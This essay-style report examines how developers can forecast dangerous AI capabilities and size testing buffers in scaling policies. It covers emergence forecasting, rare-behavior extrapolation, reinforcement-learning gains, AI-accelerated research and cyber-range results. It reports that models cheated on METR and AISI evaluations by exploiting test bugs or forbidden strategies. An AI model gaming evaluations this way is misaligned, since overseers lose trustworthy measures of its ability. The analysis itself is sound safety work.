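B is the score before the jump, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness after that. The forecaster takes checkpoints from a small model's training run, fine-tunes copies of each on different amounts of task data, and estimates how E changes with the number of examples D. Snell and colleagues used the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

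with k, α and C fitted to the results. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four benchmarks with the open model family OpenLLaMA. They predicted where the jump would appear in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true value (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the method still worked.

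| Benchmark | Furthest ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3x |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9x |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x |

The reported figure of about 4x is therefore correct for two of the four benchmarks. Only MMLU has an interval above 4x, and none reaches 6x. The GSM8K figure is somewhat generous, because it counts the earliest successful prediction even though a later one, made with more data, narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit.

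That limit still allows large errors in model size. In a further experiment with Llama 2, the researchers estimated that a jump 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model would require about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of two to three in model size. If a similar factor applied to compute, a jump forecast at 4x might arrive at less than 2x. The conversion would be different for the smaller OpenLLaMA models, and several of the actual errors were much less than 0.1 nats. Even so, a developer should convert the error into compute before relying on the method.

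The Llama 2 experiment used APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the largest model solved only 0.16 percent. The researchers forecast that performance would start to rise at 250 to 500 billion parameters, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on. To make such a forecast for a dangerous task, a developer would also need examples of success to train on, often a few hundred. Snell and colleagues cautioned that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. The forecast also covers only the start of the rise, so the developer still has to estimate how far beyond that point the danger level is.

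### Trends across public models

A forecaster can look for a pattern across existing models instead of training its own series of small ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* did this in 2024 with 77 public models from 21 families. One combination of standard benchmark scores, roughly their average, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three combinations together explained about 97 percent. Within a family, these combined scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and an S-curve relates them to the score the forecaster wants to predict.

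The researchers fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would perform on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The researchers had also published their formulas in advance, and the formulas remained accurate for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test, they used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks.

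The drawback for a buffer is that a forecaster needs a new model's benchmark scores to place it on the curve, and by then the model exists. The method can still shorten the evaluation interval. A developer could run cheap benchmarks every few days during training, use them to predict the score on an expensive test of dangerous capability, and run that test as soon as the prediction gets close to the trigger. This would fail if the developer trained the model on something that improved the dangerous skill but not the benchmark scores.

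Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting the benchmark scores of future models. They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time fitting to older models and predicting the best of the newer ones. Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main benchmark combination or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

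| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Benchmark combination | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods started from the release date, probably because a date reflects better training methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method to forecast agent performance because the Arena ratings it uses were available for almost all frontier models. A typical error of 9.5 points is large for a buffer, because going from 1 to 10.5 percent success on the 50-step curve takes about 4.2x the effective compute, which is more than a whole 4x interval. Some test periods were as short as two months, so errors over longer periods could be larger.

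In early 2025, a study forecast that by January 2026 agents would score 54 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with simple elicitation and 87 percent with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were 55 and 66 percent. The accuracy of such forecasts depends heavily on the elicitation. The study's simple agent scored about 33 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, while the best public agent scored 62.2 percent, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is three times the typical forecasting error. The researchers also expected their forecasts to be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models that weren't trained to reason at length.

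The forecast dates have wide ranges for a developer that tests every three months. The forecast for when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A cautious developer has to plan for the early end, which was only six months after the forecast was made.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a retrospective test of a related forecast, the trend in METR's time horizons. The test fits the trend only to models released before coding agents became widely used, then compares the predictions with later models. Following METR's rule, the fit excludes models with a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours, so such a test provides little evidence about the most capable agents.

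### Rare behavior in an existing model

Even a developer that knows its current model well may have tested it on far fewer prompts than its users will try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated what a model would do on many more prompts from its behavior on a small sample. For each prompt they measured the probability of a harmful output, then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts n. They took the ten highest probabilities p in the sample and fitted a straight line between log n and the score

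ψ = −log(−log p)

This is almost the same law as in PassUntil, with the number of prompts in place of the number of parameters. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective of 100,000 will produce a harmful answer in 1.7 percent of attempts.

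The researchers tested this method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But for the single most effective prompt, the average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

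The forecast covers only how the same model will behave when it faces more prompts, so it covers none of the 4x to 6x gap to the next checkpoint. It can improve the estimate of the current model's capability, and a developer that underestimates that capability will overestimate the distance to the danger level. The forecast also assumes that later prompts resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their prompts after each failure, and such attackers could succeed more often than forecast.

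### How much of the buffer a forecast can replace

| Method | Gap covered in tests | Error that could cause overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating loss | about 60x in compute | new training data changes what a given loss means |
| Fitting accuracy to compute | 6.7x | the ability is still at chance in the earlier models |
| Repeated sampling | about 2.6x | success accelerates beyond the formula |
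| Fine-tuning small models | 1.9x to 4.3x | the jump comes at a higher loss than predicted |
| Trends across public models | needs the new model's benchmark scores | the dangerous skill improves without the benchmarks |
| Forecasting agents by date | some test periods only two months | better elicitation or a new training method |
| Extrapolating rare behavior | none (same model) | attackers adapt their prompts |

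If a forecast puts the danger level at R times the current effective compute, and past forecasts have been late by up to a factor of f, the developer can count on a distance of only R/f. To replace a 6x buffer with forecasts that can be late by a factor of two, it would need to forecast the danger level 12x ahead. Fine-tuning has fallen far short of that. Even with no error, its 4.3x on MMLU would be just enough for a developer that tests every 4x and stops training during the tests.

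Fitting accuracy to compute can forecast 6.7x ahead, but only after the ability has begun to show. If success on a task builds up slowly, the developer could use the fit to estimate when it will reach the danger level. This would not help with a task that all the earlier models fail.

A developer can use any of these methods to bring a test forward, because a false alarm then leads only to an extra test. To use one to delay a test or narrow a buffer, the developer needs a record of successful forecasts on similar tasks. Four successes out of four, as in the fine-tuning study, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the same formula as for a run of failed attempts. Twenty out of twenty would lower the limit to 14 percent, and 59 out of 59 would lower it to 5 percent, if the forecasts are independent. A developer could build such a record over several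 generations of models by making one forecast per task for each new model and writing it down before seeing the result.

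## Adding gains that training compute does not capture

Most of the forecasts above predict what a model will do after more pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers can also improve a model after that stage by training it with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning it on examples of a task, connecting it to tools, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. If a model gains a dangerous ability in one of these ways between two tests, a buffer in effective compute protects the developer only if it is large enough to cover the gain.

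### What effective compute leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on datasets from fields such as coding and science, so the calculation would miss later improvements. Counting all training operations would not solve the problem, because the number of operations behind an improvement is a poor guide to its size. Reinforcement learning that adds 20 percent to the operations raises the total to only 1.2 times its previous value, far short of a 4x interval, however much the model improves.

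| Source of gain | Extra training compute | Does effective compute tracked in pretraining register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining data or methods | none | yes, if the test text suits the new training data |
| Reinforcement learning | varies widely | no |
| Fine-tuning | often under 1% of pretraining | no |
| Tools and scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work) | none, or a little fine-tuning | no |
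| More computation per answer | none | no |

The buffer therefore has to cover one more factor. If E is the gain since the last test from everything outside pretraining, expressed in effective compute, the developer needs

I × G × E ≤ B

Anthropic's original figures were a 4x interval and 1.5x for training during the tests. Multiplied together, they use up the whole sixfold buffer when E is 1, meaning there are no gains that training compute does not capture.

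### Expressing the gains in units of compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to estimate E. They take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement and measure its performance. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to perform as well without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

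In the 50-step task, learning to repair four out of five mistakes raised an agent's success rate from 0.5 to 36 percent. Without that skill, the agent would have needed 25 times the effective compute to reach 36 percent. This compute-equivalent gain of 25 is about four times the size of a sixfold buffer.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments. In one of these results, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

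| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20x | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Web browsing (WebGPT) | over 13x | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9x | none | 10x |
| Agent scaffolding, on programming problems | over 10x | none | about 80x |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |
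| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | unchanged |

These figures come from 2023 and earlier. A developer shouldn't simply multiply them together, because Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several improvements would add in combination. They also did not know how the gains change as models grow. Researchers tend to test an improvement on the tasks they designed it for. The comparison with GPT-3 probably overstates Toolformer's gain, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size by later standards, and a model with a better balance of size and text could have reached the same scores with less compute.

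A buffer only needs to cover gains that arrive after the last test. If a developer already tests its models with web access and step-by-step reasoning, the results include those gains. But a new technique could appear between two tests. Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than 5x, and a new one worth 5x would raise the required buffer to 4 × 1.5 × 5, or 30x.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

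The best recent figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which he noted does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared the loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's numbers for four OpenAI models.

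| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

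To convert o3's 22-point gain into a compute-equivalent gain, a developer has to know how much extra pretraining compute it takes to raise the score by a given amount. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o. If that took ten times the compute, and each further 10 points took another tenfold increase, o3's gain would be equivalent to about 160 times the compute. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the estimate includes the effect of o3 computing for longer per answer than GPT-4o. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the gain exceeds a sixfold buffer.

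A developer also can't assume that an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one spent on pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get a single pass or fail after a long attempt. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes an estimate by Toby Ord that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining. The scores above are compatible with this estimate, because a little information about how to use existing knowledge may improve performance a lot.

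The gains also vary by task. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, did not speed up. It gave models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. A developer should therefore expect larger gains in hacking, where a program can check whether a break-in worked, than in laboratory work that a program cannot score.

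### Whether reinforcement learning produces sudden gains

There is a theoretical reason to expect jumps on individual tasks. A model that fails every attempt gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. In the simplest version of this training, one adjustable number controls the success rate p, the model gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p changes with the amount of training t according to

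dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

Suppose the model starts at 0.1 percent success. Halfway through the training it needs to reach 50 percent, it succeeds only 0.2 percent of the time, so a developer that ran a hundred attempts at that point would probably see no successes. The model spends 89 percent of that training below 1 percent success and goes from 10 to 50 percent in the last 1.3 percent of the training.

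Real training is less abrupt because developers mix easy and hard tasks and sometimes reward partial progress. If tasks improve sharply at different times, the average climbs steadily, as it did for the five tasks spread over a 256x range of compute. Released models' average scores do look fairly smooth. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the capability trend as roughly straight both before and after reasoning models arrived in 2024. The slope was about twice as steep afterwards, which is more a lasting change of pace than a single leap.

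Comparing finished models cannot show how a particular skill grows within one training run. To find out, a developer can save checkpoints during reinforcement learning and test each on the dangerous task. It should do this even when pretraining has not advanced, since the pretraining loss will not indicate that testing is needed.

### More computation per answer

A user can often get better results from an unchanged model by spending more on each task. On the 50-step curve, an agent at 4x effective compute finishes 8 percent of its attempts. With ten attempts, it has a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To reach that rate in a single attempt, it would need about 18 times more effective compute. This assumes that attempts are independent, that failures carry no penalty, and that the user can recognize success, as a hacker usually can.

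METR (2026) argued that a score at one level of spending is a poor measure of ability if performance keeps rising with spending. It also gave reasons to think that new models typically make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A test with a low spending limit would then miss the range where the new model has improved most. The ranking of models can also depend on the limit. In a discussion under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord noted that the curves of task length against cost for several OpenAI models cross, so the cheapest model for a short task is not always the cheapest for a long one.

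A developer can run each test at several spending levels, up to what a serious attacker could afford, and measure the buffer from the result at the highest level. If performance is still rising at that point, the distance to the danger level is shorter than the measured buffer.

### Counting in months

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between assessments to account for these gains. The 2025 version required a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the effect of those methods. Such a metric is hard to find because the effect varies widely by task. In the survey, the same training produced a gain worth over 3,900x on one task and no gain on many others. Anthropic also wanted its assessments to leave headroom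 for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the following months, but conceded that these were very difficult to estimate.

A clock works only if progress per month is fairly steady. To compare it with an interval in compute, a developer needs the yearly growth g in effective compute:

months = 12 × ln(I) / ln(g)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute triples in a year and better algorithms make it three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81x.

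| Rate of progress | Growth in a year | Time for 4x | Time for 1.5x | Time for 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9x | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 17x | 5.8 months | 1.7 months | 7.5 months |
| Twice as fast | 81x | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 4.9 months |
| Three times as fast | 729x | 2.5 months | 0.7 months | 3.3 months |

The 1.5x column lists the time available for testing while training continues. A developer has about two months at the baseline rate and about five weeks at double that rate.

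In six months, capability grows by the equivalent of a 3x increase in training compute at the baseline rate and 9x at double that rate. If the extra growth comes from pretraining, the 4x rule requires a test after 3.8 months. If it comes from reinforcement learning or better scaffolding, only the six-month limit applies, and a model could go from just under the trigger to well past a sixfold buffer before the next test. A developer that relies on a time limit should therefore shorten it in proportion as progress speeds up.

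The 9x figure is an example, and real rates may differ. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates efficiency gains by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9x a year. If compute also triples each year, a combined 4x gain would take 9.6 months. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the study covers only pretraining. It also compares models by benchmark scores, because their training data differed too much to compare their loss on a fixed text.

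### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the first long public record of its pretraining progress, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It covers OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and tests how well each one predicts code from the company's codebase that OpenAI kept out of the model's training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which with natural logarithms means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

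OpenAI gave log-perplexity values for 13 models. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal model (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

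The time between tests should not shrink to a seventh just because loss falls seven times faster. Fitting seven years of growth at 9x a year into one year would multiply effective compute almost five million times. The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because loss had been falling so slowly before. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models still improved greatly in that time, through reinforcement learning and reasoning. A developer that scheduled its tests by loss alone would have tested too rarely in those years.

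Several things could explain the change of pace. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Pachocki also credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a lesser extent, though he reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. If gw is right, the fast pace may not last, because OpenAI can apply that backlog of research only once.

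Pachocki names four limits of the measure:

- Companies use different test data and training mixtures, which makes their numbers hard to compare.
- It does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on the data.

The unknown floor matters for any buffer stated in loss, because a small drop in loss near the floor can bring a large gain in ability. A margin of 0.05 that was safe at a loss of 0.9 might be too narrow at 0.7. The early part of the curve is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If it didn't, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, since longer tokens are harder to predict.

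Even with a perfect record of loss, nobody could have predicted the jump in mathematical ability. Pachocki wrote that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss, and thezvi questioned how much of the jump the lower loss had caused, since everything else was improving too.

### When AI speeds up AI research

If models help to build their successors, the rate in the conversion table rises over time, and an interval chosen for last year's rate becomes too long. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed a buffer for this danger. The proposed danger level is AI that triples the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. If a company had been halving the compute it needs every year, a tripled pace would mean an 8x gain in a year from better training methods alone. The trigger level is a doubling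 of the pace, plausibly because of AI, so that three years' worth of progress takes 18 months. A company that reached the trigger level would pause unless it had strong protections, including security against theft by states.

An 18-month window reacts slowly to a sudden change. If the pace suddenly tripled, nine months would pass before the window contained three years' worth of progress. By then, better software would have multiplied effective compute by 4.8, and with training compute tripling every year, the total gain would be about 11x. Forethought allowed a shorter window, one year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely causing the speedup. That threshold would be reached after three months, with a total gain of about 2.2x. Forethought also asked companies to measure their pace every two months and to test whether models can do AI research tasks on their own, because a doubled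 pace gives little warning if a tripled one follows soon after. It also suggested rerunning tests more often when progress is faster and limiting how fast a company may advance with its current safety procedures.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the findings. METR estimates that as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out more computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

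Outsiders have interpreted the trend differently. OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it, and nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have had the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits the data well. The cause hardly matters for the next interval, because if capability is growing twice as fast, 4x takes half as long either way. It matters more for later intervals, because a boost from a new training method may level off, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep shortening them.

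Direct evidence on how much AI helps researchers is mixed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic points out in its policy that doubling output need not double progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, in which the best two agents achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 percent. The agents started from a version that people had already heavily optimized, and newer models have appeared since.

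In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted.

These figures do not rule out a speed-up, because progress can fall short of a forecast and still be faster than a year earlier. While estimates of the rate differ this much, a cautious developer should use the faster ones to decide when to test next. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, if a developer schedules a test 7.6 months ahead and then progresses at double the expected rate, it will have gained 16x by the time it tests.

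## Checking the buffer against successive frontier models

Released models offer a check on these estimates. If the capability gain from one model to the next was larger than a buffer would have covered, a developer relying on that buffer would have overshot it, whatever caused the gain. The check requires a common unit, because index points, task lengths and simulated break-ins are hard to compare.

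### Jumps in years of progress

The research group AI Impacts needed such a unit when it looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, quotes its measure, which is how many years of progress at the usual rate happened at once:

jump in years = (new value − value the earlier trend predicted for that date) / earlier gain per year

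If a score had been rising by 6 points a year and a new model lands 9 points above the line, the jump is 1.5 years. A buffer also has to cover the part of the gain that everyone expected, so a developer should count the whole rise since its last test:

progress between tests = (new value − last tested value) / earlier gain per year

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative figure, a 4x interval equals 7.6 months of progress and a 6x buffer equals 9.8 months.

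AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The study is little help in sizing a buffer, because AI Impacts looked for jumps of ten years or more, and a jump of ten months is enough to use up a sixfold buffer.

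The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends on which earlier trend the analyst draws. The land speed record never jumped by more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through all the records. When AI Impacts divided the same history into several straight lines, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The same problem arises when measuring AI progress.

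### The capabilities index since 2023

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The highest score in its data through mid-August 2026 is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (90 percent interval 159.3 to 165.8).

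The largest jump in the series came with the change of pace in late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 six months later, a rise of 12.7 points. At the slower trend of 6 points a year, that is 2.1 years of progress. But Epoch AI fitted that trend with models released as late as February 2025, so a forecaster in June 2024 could not have used it. A line drawn then from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted only 3 points a year, which makes the rise equal to 4.2 years of progress. At the later rate of 14 points a year, it equals 11 months. All three figures exceed 9.8 months, though a developer could also have tested the reasoning models released between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

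Since then, the steps from one record holder to the next have been much smaller. The table lists the five largest steps since o1-mini, the first reasoning model to hold the record.

| New record holder | Gain in points | Months since the last record | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
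| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

None of these steps would have used up a sixfold buffer, and all but the first would have used less than a third of it. The comparison makes the buffer look better than it is, though, because several companies take turns setting records, and a single company's own models are usually further apart. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a score of 133.1. R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, scored 139.7 when it was released 25 days later. The two models' error ranges do not overlap. At 6 points a year, the only rate DeepSeek could have known at the time, the gain equaled 13 months of progress.

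Analysts also disagree somewhat about when the pace changed and by how much. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 13 to 18. There is little doubt that the pace increased, but a developer that dated the change to October would have kept its old testing schedule six months longer than one that dated it to April.

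For early September 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicts that a record-setting model will score 165.3, with a 90 percent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. That interval spans 7.6 months of progress, so a new model could be almost five months ahead of the trend and still fall within it. A developer that sizes its buffer from the trend line alone does not account for this variation.

The public index had no upward jump in mid-2026. By August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, and the record was about seven weeks behind the trend. Companies' internal models may be further ahead. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made it harder to explain as a single step up at Mythos. A company also has to protect its internal models from theft, so it should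 check its buffer against them.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, seems a better guide to what agents can do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

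Because horizons grow exponentially, the conversion into months uses doublings:

months of progress = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

One doubling equals 6.8 months of progress at the rate METR measured in 2025, or 4.3 months at Moss's faster estimate from 2026. Either would be a large gain in two months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the faster rate, and taking GPT-5.2's 6 hours as exact, the change between the two models could be anything from a loss of one month of progress to a gain of 15. The data therefore can't show whether a sixfold buffer would have held between them.

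The tests contain too few long tasks to narrow that range. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR says the choice of tasks often shifts an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

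Cheating adds more uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent program. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the lowest and highest are 20 months of progress apart, about twice the time a sixfold buffer covers.

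Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring whether a model can do the work as specified, but in a test of hacking ability it can hide the skill being tested, since much of hacking is finding unintended ways through a system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

AISI measures its own time horizons for cyber tasks and has repeatedly underestimated how fast they grow. In November 2025, it estimated that they doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026, AISI's estimate for the 80 percent horizon was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. A developer that planned for an eight-month doubling time would expect the horizon to grow 2.8-fold in a year, but with a 4.7-month doubling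 time it would grow 5.9-fold.

### From no successes to every run

AISI also reported the sharpest change between two recent models. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to design and build and, unlike its earlier ranges, has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

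| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The "five hours" in some headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

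Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, that the software lacked recent security updates, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

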